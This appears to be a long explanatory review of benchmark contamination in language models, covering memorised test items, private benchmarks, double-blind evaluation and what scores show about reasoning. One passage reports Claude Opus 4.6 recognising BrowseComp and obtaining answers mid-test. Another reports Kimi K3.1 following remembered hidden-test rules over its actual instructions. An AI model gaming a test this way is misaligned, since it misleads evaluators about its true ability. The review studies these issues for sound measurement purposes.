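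Completion is stronger evidence of memorisation when the missing part contains something arbitrary. Many models could guess that a bakery "sells" rolls, but few would guess the number 59. Reproducing a problem that was nowhere in the input is more convincing, because in a completion test the tester supplies half the problem.

### Base models that write out the rest of the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested whether four public base models would reproduce questions from 20 benchmarks. Each model got a few solved examples and a test question, as in an ordinary evaluation, but the researchers let it keep writing after its answer. A base model normally goes on to invent more questions in the same format, but some of these models wrote out real questions from the same benchmark.

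The study counts a problem as leaked only if the model reproduces the full question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, all in the same generated item. Differences in capital letters and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase does not count, nor does a program that does the same job in different words. The next table gives the share of each test that the models reproduced, in percent:

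| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

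In one output, ERNIE answered an OpenBookQA question and then wrote 15 more questions in the order they appear in the test set. Fourteen of them matched the test questions completely. Nobody could work out that order from the questions, so ERNIE's training data almost certainly included a copy of the test file. This doesn't show whether Baidu put it there on purpose.

The WinoGrande figures do not show memorisation. The test's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, the weaker of two surgeons gets the "easier" cases and the better one gets the "harder" cases. A model that sees one sentence can write the other without having seen it before, which explains why all four models have nearly the same rate.

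The strict rule can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the matching solution, presumably because it had learned the solutions from HumanEval.

### How much the leaked problems added to the scores

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recalculated each model's average with every leaked problem marked wrong, and called the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE fell from first place to last. The last column below is a rough recalculation, based on the published figures, that excludes the leaked problems.

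| Base model | Original average | Leaked problems marked wrong | Leaked problems left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | about 84 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | about 80 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | about 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | about 78 |

ERNIE ranks last by one method and first by the other. Marking a leaked problem wrong assumes that the model could not have solved it unaided. Because 80.1% of GSM8K was marked wrong for ERNIE, it could score at most 19.9%. It scored 17.2%, so it solved about 86% of the problems that still counted. The Anti-Hack score is therefore a lower bound on ability, at least if the probe found all the leaks. It also counts false matches in WinoGrande as wrong answers, and these account for about a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3.

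Even with the leaked problems left out, ERNIE's score is probably too high. The remaining problems may include leaks that the probe missed, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on some problems from a test can help with the others. On HumanEval, only six problems remain, which is far too few for a meaningful score.

The published figures also show whether ERNIE did better on the problems it had reproduced:

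| Benchmark | Problems reproduced | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Main | 155 of 448 | 76% | 50% | 26 points |
| GSM8K | about 1,057 of 1,319 | 92% | about 86% | about 6 points |
| OpenBookQA | 427 of 500 | 99% | 97% | about 2 points |

As the recall formula predicts, the difference is largest where the model is weakest on unseen problems. For GPQA, the 95% interval for the difference is about 17 to 35 points. ERNIE scored 50% on the other GPQA questions, about what the other three models scored on the whole test (48% to 51%), so the leak could explain its entire lead there. But the reproduced questions might be easier. The other models' accuracy on the same 155 questions would help settle this, since none of them reproduced any GPQA question together with its options.

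But ERNIE got 37 of those 155 questions wrong, although it had written out all of them with the correct answers in other runs. If the reproduced questions are as hard as the rest, the recall formula implies that it used a remembered answer on only about half of them. On GSM8K, it would probably have got most of the leaked problems right anyway. So even when a model can reproduce a question word for word, its correct answer may not have come from memory.

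### Recalled fixes in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns, looking for signs that they had memorised it. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that fixed a login bug in Django. Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind a fix in the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini gave details of a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

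GPT-5 had the correct fix in front of it and could have revealed too much of it to the models being tested, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. The same procedure found much rarer and milder traces on SWE-bench Pro, and no complete fix, which also makes it unlikely that GPT-5's hints explain the results. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many tasks each model had recalled. It also tested only non-reasoning models, so the probe provides little direct evidence about reasoning models.

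The evidence that memory raised scores comes from faulty tasks. The 138 tasks in OpenAI's audit were those that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each. The 59.4% with serious faults break down as follows:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the fix.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
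- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These were the hard cases, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

In one faulty task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the task description, so a programmer could write a good fix and still fail. It is hard to tell whether a model solved a sound task from memory or by reasoning. If it passes this one, memory is the most likely explanation apart from a lucky guess.

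GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If memorisation explains all 31 passes, it added about 6 points to the model's score. In a Django task, the model's chain of thought included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. Django's public release notes contain that information, so GPT-5.2 could have learned it without seeing the benchmark. Chen and colleagues' results on disguised projects also suggested familiarity with the code more than with the benchmark's task descriptions.

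### Rules that appeared only in hidden tests

Terminal-Bench gives coding agents realistic command-line tasks and grades the results with tests that the agent can't see. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that in 23.3% of its attempts, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 stated rules from these tests as if they were part of its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 kept following the old rule.

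That last result is the best evidence here that memory affects what a model does, because the remembered rule overrode the text the model was given. A model might fail MaxxBench's altered tasks simply because they are harder than the originals, but in this case K3.1 itself stated the old rule.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a replication on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule while working on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 did so on 1 of 63 (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66.

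An automatic judge produced these counts, and some of the matches may be sensible guesses. In a task that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Music textbooks give similar ranges, so a model could know them without having seen the task. A match in a task about radioactivity in food is harder to explain this way. K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction to its calculation but rejected it because its instructions supposedly forbade it. The task contained no such instruction, but the resulting answer was within the range that the tests accept.

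Kimi K3 is a useful control because both models faced the same tasks and the same judge. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the newer model has the same base and differs mainly in its later training, which included far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The newer model therefore probably learned the rules at that stage. Reinforcement learning could teach them without showing the model a test, because attempts that happen to follow a hidden rule earn a higher reward.

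It is unclear how much this raised K3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Moonshot reports as 65.7%. If the model passed every task in which it stated a hidden rule, and would have failed them all without the rule, its score without recall would be about 51%. That estimate is probably too low, since many of the rules may not have affected whether the model passed. However, the judge could only count rules that the model wrote down, so it may have missed some recall.

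### Leaks that people found in the training data

In July 2026, outsiders found test questions in the published training data of Soofi S, an open model from a German research consortium. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) explains how the questions got there. The consortium had meant to train the model on rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no practice questions, but on Hugging Face its test questions carry the default label "train". The data collection software selected questions by this label, so the training data included rephrased GPQA questions in English and in machine-translated German.

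Nobody had noticed the leak from the scores. During training, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or 22 more correct answers. This looked like normal progress because other scores were rising too. The leak may explain some or all of the gain, but finding out would require training a second model without the rephrased questions.

The consortium removed GPQA from its results, which did not change the ranking of the models it had compared. One of its partners, Ellamind, also confirmed the results on test data it had withheld. This is some reassurance about Soofi's other scores, though Ellamind has an interest in the results. Neither check shows how much the GPQA score was inflated.

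A search of the training data can find copies that a model would never recite. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on Nvidia's models, describes leaked items that the developers removed after a judge flagged them. Some were MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese. A few of these asked for something derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Such a problem shares almost no word sequences with the original, but training on it still teaches a model the original answer. In other cases, the answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, was an intermediate step in a longer problem.

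The developers also found almost word-for-word copies of Terminal-Bench tasks among the prompts for reinforcement learning. This makes it more plausible that Terminal-Bench tasks in Moonshot's data explain Kimi K3.1's hidden rules, though it doesn't show that the data contained them.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), overlap with the training data is associated with differences in scores. Of the 450 problems in its original logic test, 175 shared a 13-word run with the training data, because both came from the same collection. Removing them changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model. Since the overlapping problems made up 39% of the test, accuracy on them differed from accuracy on the rest by anywhere from less than 2 points to about 57.

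The study takes this unevenness as a sign that some versions had memorised more than others. That seems likely, since all the versions were given the same problems and a difference in difficulty should have affected them more evenly. But problems from the same collection can share long phrases without being copies, and weaker versions may have struggled more with whichever group was harder.

### Why finding no trace proves little

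None of the four base models reproduced a MATH-500 problem together with its answer, though three wrote out the full text of a few problems (at most 2% of the test). The low rates could mean that few of the problems were in the models' training data, or that the data contained translations like those Nvidia found. The reproduction test would also have missed the rephrased questions in Soofi's data, even if the model had recited them perfectly.

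Reproduction rates also depend on how much text a model may write. In the reproduction test, the limit was 256 tokens on MMLU and 1,024 on OpenBookQA, so each MMLU run had much less room for further questions. ERNIE's lower rate on MMLU (6.9%, compared with 85.4% on OpenBookQA) therefore doesn't show that its training data contained a smaller share of MMLU.

The test is also hard to apply to finished reasoning models. It relies on the model continuing to write after its answer, as base models do, but developers train finished models to stop there. Many companies never release the base model. Wang and colleagues' experiments showed that later training can also hide the traces that likelihood measures rely on. If a problem leaked only during reinforcement learning, the model's training may never have included a written solution that it could recite.

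Searching the training data avoids most of these difficulties, but it requires access to that data. Outsiders could find the GPQA questions only because the consortium had published its data.

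## When private sets leak or cannot be checked

Comparing public with private scores only works if the private problems have stayed out of the training data. If the training data included some of them too, both scores are inflated and the gap shrinks. If a model recalls a share *q* of the public answers and a share *r* of the private ones, the recall formula gives a gap of (*q* − *r*)(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's true accuracy. For a model with a true accuracy of 50% that recalls 20% of the public answers, the gap is 10 points if it recalls none of the private ones. If it also recalls 15% of the private answers, the gap is only 2.5 points, and the private score is 7.5 points too high.

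The first time anyone tests a commercial model on a private benchmark, the model's developer receives the questions. Supporters of private benchmarks nevertheless sometimes treat leakage as a solved problem. According to the description of a 2026 session at ICLR, contamination becomes "impossible by design" if a model has never seen the benchmark.

### How a private set leaks

If the bakery problem belonged to a private set, a tester would send it to a company's interface as readable text. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare this with a school exam. Pupils forget most of the questions, but a company's server receives an exact copy of each one.

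The company may keep that copy in its logs. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing on behalf of Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, warn that such arrangements could still fail by accident and let prompts into later training data. Nobody outside the company can check whether this has happened.

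A log would contain the question and the model's reply, but not the answer key. A person or a stronger model would have to supply the correct answer, 25, before the bakery problem became a useful training example. In Wang and colleagues' short reinforcement-learning runs, leaking questions without worked solutions hardly changed scores, so logged prompts may do less harm than a published file with solutions.

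Repeated testing can make scores on a private set less reliable even if no problem leaks, as may have happened with ARC-AGI-1. An entrant who can change one answer at a time and see the exact score learns whether each change was right. A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta did this with 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

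Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model on a private set of 100 problems, and each version has a true accuracy of 78%. The standard error of each score is about 4 points. If the scores were independent, the highest would on average be about 8 points, or two standard errors, above the true accuracy. The real inflation would be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to solve the same problems.

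Private problems can also leak through the people who write them. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to AI developers. A contractor who writes the bakery problem for a private test might, a week later, write a very similar one about a pottery for a client's training set without copying anything. Truong and colleagues warn that such overlap could favour Scale AI's clients, and that annotators who both write training data and judge models may bring the same preferences to both jobs. Their argument is based on incentives. Measuring the overlap would require access to the test and the clients' training data, which are both private.

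A model with web access may also find answers during a test. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model recognised BrowseComp, a test of web research, and obtained answers while taking it. The effect on the score seems to have been small. After flagging 11 unintended solutions, Anthropic corrected the model's multi-agent score only from 86.81% to 86.57%, because the model still solved eight of the 11 problems without the leaks. A model should not be able to reach the answer key to a private set, but if it searches for help with a private problem, it may send parts of the problem to a search engine, and so into another company's logs.

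### Replacing problems before they wear out

The obvious remedy is to keep changing the problems. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, is building a system to do this for AILuminate, a private benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to hazardous prompts. The first version has 24,000 prompts, with others in reserve. MLCommons plans to retire prompts when they stop distinguishing between models, when scores reach the ceiling, or when they start to give the same information as other prompts.

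These signs do not show whether a prompt has stopped being useful because it leaked or because models improved. Testers could distinguish the two by randomly choosing which prompts to use and which to hold in reserve, then later running a new model on both groups. If the model did better on the used prompts, those prompts would probably have leaked through testing. A random split avoids the matching problems of replicas, but it needs a large supply of prompts.

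MLCommons reports that BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmarks, gave AILuminate a longevity score of 75 out of 100, compared with a median of 5 for the 26 benchmarks assessed. The score rates how well a benchmark guards against known failures, not how much of it has leaked. MLCommons expects AILuminate to degrade over time.

### What outsiders cannot check

Keeping a test private hides its mistakes as well as its problems, as FrontierMath's many errors showed. A reader who sees only a score cannot tell whether a model failed because it reasoned badly or because the answer key was wrong.

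Readers can't judge how difficult private problems are, or whether they test what the benchmark's name suggests. Truong and colleagues give the example of a test of "general intelligence" that might mostly measure programming or factual recall. They also note that researchers cannot reproduce SEAL's results, analyse errors on particular problems, or confirm that a model had not seen the test.

Conflicts of interest matter more when nobody can check a benchmark's content. The benchmark's owner may depend on the companies it tests to provide money, access or permission to publish. Even a neutral owner may need their cooperation. MLCommons has to send thousands of prompts that would normally trigger a company's abuse detection, so it makes agreements with the companies beforehand. This is sensible, but it could let a company identify the test traffic.

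### Private problems with a public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content, mainly its questions and answers, private and replacing it regularly. They would publish all of the design, which covers the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, whose owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

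They support the secrecy with models from economics. In work by Ederer and colleagues, an employer rewards several tasks without revealing how much each one counts. Similarly, a developer who knew that algebra made up 90% of the score on a mathematics benchmark could neglect geometry, while one who did not know would have reason to work on both. The benefit of secrecy depends on assumptions, including that the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the tester does. Openness can be better if developers respond to known criteria by improving their models generally instead of gaming the test.

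The proposal is unclear about whether scoring methods should be private. Truong and colleagues count the rule for matching a model's output to the answer key as content, which would make it private, but they also list scoring methods among the things to publish. This matters because the scoring method alone can change a result considerably, as it did for Claude 3 Opus on GSM1k. In most cases, an owner could publish the scoring program without revealing any problems.

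Publishing a problem set's design would not expose an error in its private answer key, either. To find one, an independent person, such as an auditor working under a confidentiality agreement, has to see the problems.

Advocates of fully open benchmarks would rather publish everything and deal with leakage by continually adding new problems. According to Truong and colleagues, their main reasons are that hidden parts can conceal bias, reduce outside scrutiny and favour whoever has privileged access. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly all of its prompts, model outputs and scoring code, but withholds some medical items to protect patients. Openness makes errors easier to trace. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a team that reran models on HELM tasks. Most of the results matched the official ones, and where they did not, the team identified faults in the procedure.

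But public problems do not stay new for long, so without a private set it is hard to check whether a model had the answers beforehand. An owner could get some of the benefits of both by keeping problems private while they are in use, then publishing them with their answers when they are retired.

### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They concluded that hiding test data does not appear to prevent saturation. If leakage were the main reason that benchmarks lose their value, the private ones should have lasted longer.

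Saturation here means that the leading models' scores have become too close to tell apart. It is not a measure of how fast scores rise. The study takes the scores of the best and fifth-best models, *s*₁ and *s*₅, on a benchmark with *n* problems, and calculates

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √{ [ *s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅) ] / √*n* }

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The saturation index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. On MATH-500, the scores are 99.2% and 98.2%, which gives an index of 0.92, or "very high" saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

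The formula uses √*n* where the usual standard error has *n*. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis, but it treats MATH-500 as if it had only 22 problems. If the formula used all 500, MATH-500's index would be 0.14, which counts as "low". When the researchers switched to the full number of problems, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original index, but only 18% kept the same label.

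A bigger weakness is that only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even the best possible result for secrecy, with none of the four saturated compared with 29 of the other 56, would give a p-value of 0.11 on Fisher's exact test. The index contains more information than a yes-or-no count, but with four private benchmarks the study could detect only a very large difference, so its result does not rule out private sets lasting considerably longer than public ones.

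If private and public benchmarks do saturate at similar rates, leakage may not be the main reason scores rise. Models may have become good enough to solve both kinds of problem. Claude Fable 5's high scores on FrontierMath are independent evidence of such progress. The study also shows that scores can bunch together without an obvious leak. On LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions to limit contamination, the top five models scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of one another.

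Private sets may also leak, or developers may train on similar problems. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to a fixed format encourages developers to optimise for it, even without a leak. This fits the signs of heavy training on ARC-AGI tasks and the experiments in which training on half of a benchmark raised scores on the other half.

The saturation index cannot show which of these readings is correct, because leakage can raise or lower it. If all five leading models have memorised the same answers, their scores will cluster near the top, but if only one has, it will pull ahead and the benchmark will look less saturated. A better test would compare the same models on old and unused problems from each private benchmark. Equal scores would be evidence against leakage through testing, but not against practice on similar problems.

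### A test that neither side can read

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI systems, reported a trial of what they call double-blind evaluation. It lets a tester run private prompts on a private model without the tester disclosing the prompts or the developer disclosing the model. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, on AILuminate's reserve prompts, which no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

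The method relies on a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory so that even the cloud company running it cannot read the contents. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One side starts the enclave, which produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside it. Both sides check that this is the software they agreed on.
2. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the tester uploads the prompts and any testing code.
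3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

The access in AVERI's test was as follows, according to Trask and colleagues, OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026):

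| Material | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Yes | No |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | In part |
| Test prompts | No | Yes |
| Model's responses | No | Yes |
| Results | Confidential report from AVERI | Yes |

If the enclave works as intended, it keeps the test prompts out of the company's logs. Testers could then use the same prompts on several companies' models without giving any company a copy. An earlier trial in 2024 used only public material (GPT-2 and five questions from a biology dataset), so there were no real secrets to protect.

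The trial still required AVERI to trust Google in several ways. Some of the model's code used Google's own components, which AVERI could not fully inspect or restrict to the approved list. Google's cloud hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave is meant to protect users from an untrustworthy cloud company, but here the cloud company also owned the model. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its published source to confirm that the two match. AVERI knew it could not inspect all the code and accepted the arrangement.

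Double-blind testing also cannot undo an earlier leak, stop a contractor from writing similar problems for a developer, or correct a bad answer key. Encryption alone does not prove that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. Developers who receive a score after every test can still adapt to the benchmark or publish only their best result.

AVERI graded the responses on its own, and nobody published a score for Gemini. The trial therefore shows that the procedure can be carried out, but it provides no comparison between public and private sets. AVERI took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies, but it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

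Applying the method to large reasoning models will be harder, because Flash-Lite fitted on a single Nvidia H100 chip while the largest models need many connected machines. Nvidia measured the extra computation at less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main burden. Tests that require web search would need a different arrangement, because the protection depends on code that cannot send data out.

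### What to disclose with a private score

Canada's innovation ministry, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. For a private benchmark, readers would need at least the following:

- Who has seen the questions and who has seen the answers, including the developer of any model in the comparison.
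- Which models earlier tests have used the problems on, how the questions reached them, and what the companies agreed to do with their logs.
- How many versions of the model the developer tested, and whether the published score is the first, the best or an average.
- Who wrote, paid for and owns the problems, whether the writers also produce training data, and who can block publication.
- Who checked the answer key, how many errors they found, and what has changed since.
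- How many problems the set contains, how many separate sources or templates they come from, and the margin of error that follows.
- The prompt, tools, web access, number of attempts and scoring rule.
- The evidence that the public and private problems are equally difficult for models, such as a clean reference model's score on each.

None of this requires the owner to reveal a current problem. The owner could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answers before testing begins. When the owner retires the problems and publishes them, anyone could confirm that they are the originals and check the answer key, although people may have relied on the scores for years by then.

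## Does success on unseen problems show reasoning?

Suppose a model solves 78% of a private set, and it is certain that neither the problems nor close copies of them were in its training data. Getting from that score to the claim that the model can reason takes several steps:

1. The model correctly answered problems it had not seen.
2. It must therefore have worked out the answers.
3. Working them out took reasoning.
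4. A model that can reason about these problems can reason about others.

Keeping the problems private supports only the first claim. Whether the other claims hold depends on what the problems require, how the model solved them and what "reasoning" means.

### Three definitions of reasoning

| Reasoning as | What it requires | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Solving problems unlike those the model practised on | Set unfamiliar kinds of task |
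| Adaptive computation | Choosing each step in the light of the last, and stopping when the goal is reached | Set problems that need different numbers of steps |
| A valid chain that causes the answer | Correct steps that the model actually relied on | Check the steps, then change one and see whether the answer changes |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) emphasise generalisation in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They use psychologists' distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve novel problems, and crystallised intelligence, accumulated knowledge and know-how. On this view, an unpublished problem about selling rolls is hardly new to a model trained on thousands of similar ones.

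Nwadike and colleagues treat reasoning as a search. Starting from a problem *x*, the model passes through intermediate states

*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), …, *s*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁)

and stops at the first one that meets the goal. Both the choice of each step *f* and the moment of stopping must depend on what the model has found so far. The original bakery problem doesn't need this, because multiplying and then subtracting works whatever the numbers are. But suppose a solver wants to know how many trays the bakery has to open to sell 59 rolls, and counts up tray by tray: 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, stop. For 20 rolls, the same procedure would stop at 24.

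This is why they care about the written chain of thought. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can only run a search of limited length before it starts writing. Writing down intermediate results removes that limit. They cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised model can carry out any computation of a given length if it is allowed to write that many steps. So a model that writes long chains could in principle reason in this sense, but the proof doesn't show that any particular chain contains reasoning.

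A system can meet one definition of reasoning and fail another. A sudoku program searches, adapts and stops at the right moment, but it can only solve sudoku. A model that has memorised the answer "25" and then writes out the correct sums has produced a valid chain of steps, but those steps did not cause its answer.

### What a reasoning benchmark measures

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test score is evidence for a claim about what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks, 18.5% of which were about reasoning. Most of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

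When a term has no agreed definition, Bean and colleagues suggest at least stating what doesn't count, such as "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". A private set can rule out memorised answers, but it doesn't show what else might produce a good score. GSM8K, for instance, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, and a model could fail because it lacks any one of them. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

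Benchmark scores may not distinguish reasoning from knowledge. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks ranked the models too similarly to separate the two concepts. When the researchers tried to predict which questions each model would get right, assuming a single ability behind both kinds of benchmark worked about as well as assuming two.

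Reasoning and knowledge may still be distinct abilities despite this result. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a far larger model tends to be better at everything, so the rankings would agree even if the two abilities were distinct. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability. On many benchmarks they also told the models to reply with only a number or a similarly short answer, which may have kept ordinary chat models from writing out their steps. Still, the result means that a high rank on a benchmark with "reasoning" in its description is weak evidence of reasoning in particular.

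### New problems, familiar templates

A model can solve some new problems without reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues give an example from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". A model can pick the right answer by associating "people" with "populated", even if the question has never appeared before. They call this comprehension, and place it between memorisation and reasoning.

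Heavy practice can turn harder problems into something similar. They give the example of the 10,001st GSM8K-style question, which a model may answer by what they call "muscle memory". Angulo and colleagues describe this as a new item with an old template, and argue that it differs from other contamination because it leaves no inflated score to detect. The meaning of the score changes, because it now measures familiarity with a type of problem.

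One reply is that people learn this way too. A pupil who has done hundreds of sums about shops stops thinking about each one, and nobody concludes that the pupil can't reason. Some of what people do in everyday life may also be pattern matching, and *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models share mechanisms for it. Its questions include where Chicago is in relation to Ali, who was facing the city and has turned right. When the researchers repeated the questions that people had got wrong, the new answers were moderately consistent with the first ones, so at least some of the errors were probably more than momentary slips.

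Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept that shortcuts are valuable but think they make reasoning harder to measure. Suppose the task is to decide whether two colours are enough to colour the dots of a network so that no two linked dots match. A solver who knows the relevant theorem only has to look for a loop with an odd number of dots. Finding one proves that two colours are not enough, but it is little evidence of how well the solver would do without the theorem.

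So a model should be judged on whether it can tell when its method applies, not on whether it learned the method by practice. A pupil who has drilled the bakery sum without understanding it may not notice when the question changes from rolls to full trays. The hard edits in *MATH-Perturb* test this by making the usual method fail. For tests with altered problems, Angulo and colleagues add the precaution of settling the alterations before scoring anything and reporting the scores on both the original and altered problems with their margins of error. They treat a drop larger than chance would explain as evidence of template-following, but not as proof.

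### Why a gap does not prove inability

A gap between public and private scores does not show that a model cannot reason, either, because a model can recall some answers and work out others. If leakage caused the whole gap for the model that scored 85% on public problems and 78% on private ones, the recall formula implies that it recalled about 32 of every 100 public answers and worked out about 53 of the other 68. It could also have worked out about 25 of the 32 it recalled, so only about 7 of its 85 correct answers depended on the leak.

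Phi-2's results on GSM1k fit this picture, since it had one of the larger gaps but still solved half of the new problems.

### Checking the argument as well as the answer

A correct final answer can come from a bad argument. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 that reached the correct answer, 24 contained a false step.

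Most of the false steps did not undermine the solution. In eight solutions, the model made the mistake while exploring an idea or later corrected it. Seven of the mistakes were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that did not affect the answer. Only two solutions reached the right answer by an argument that failed. One question asked, in part, whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered "lowers" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity, so the answer does not follow, although the frequency does fall.

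So for these models, a right answer to a hard question usually came with a sound argument. The count of 24 is approximate, because the human and AI reviewers agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. Yeadon and colleagues also did not count a missing justification as an error, and they used only questions with exact answers, which are hard to guess. On multiple-choice tests, right answers probably come with bad arguments more often.

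Proof competitions are a stricter test because graders mark the argument. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the expanded MathArena platform, reports that GPT-5.5 earned 98% of the marks on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model available before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% on that year's problems. GPT-5.5 came out about a month after the 2026 contest, so there is a small possibility that its developers had trained it on the problems.

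The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested models on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which appeared after all of the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have seen them in training. A proof scored 7 only if it was complete, and 0 if it left any essential step unproved. Another frontier model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest in both of the agent programs that the researchers compared. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in one program and 32.0 in the other, so the results depend on the software as well as the model.

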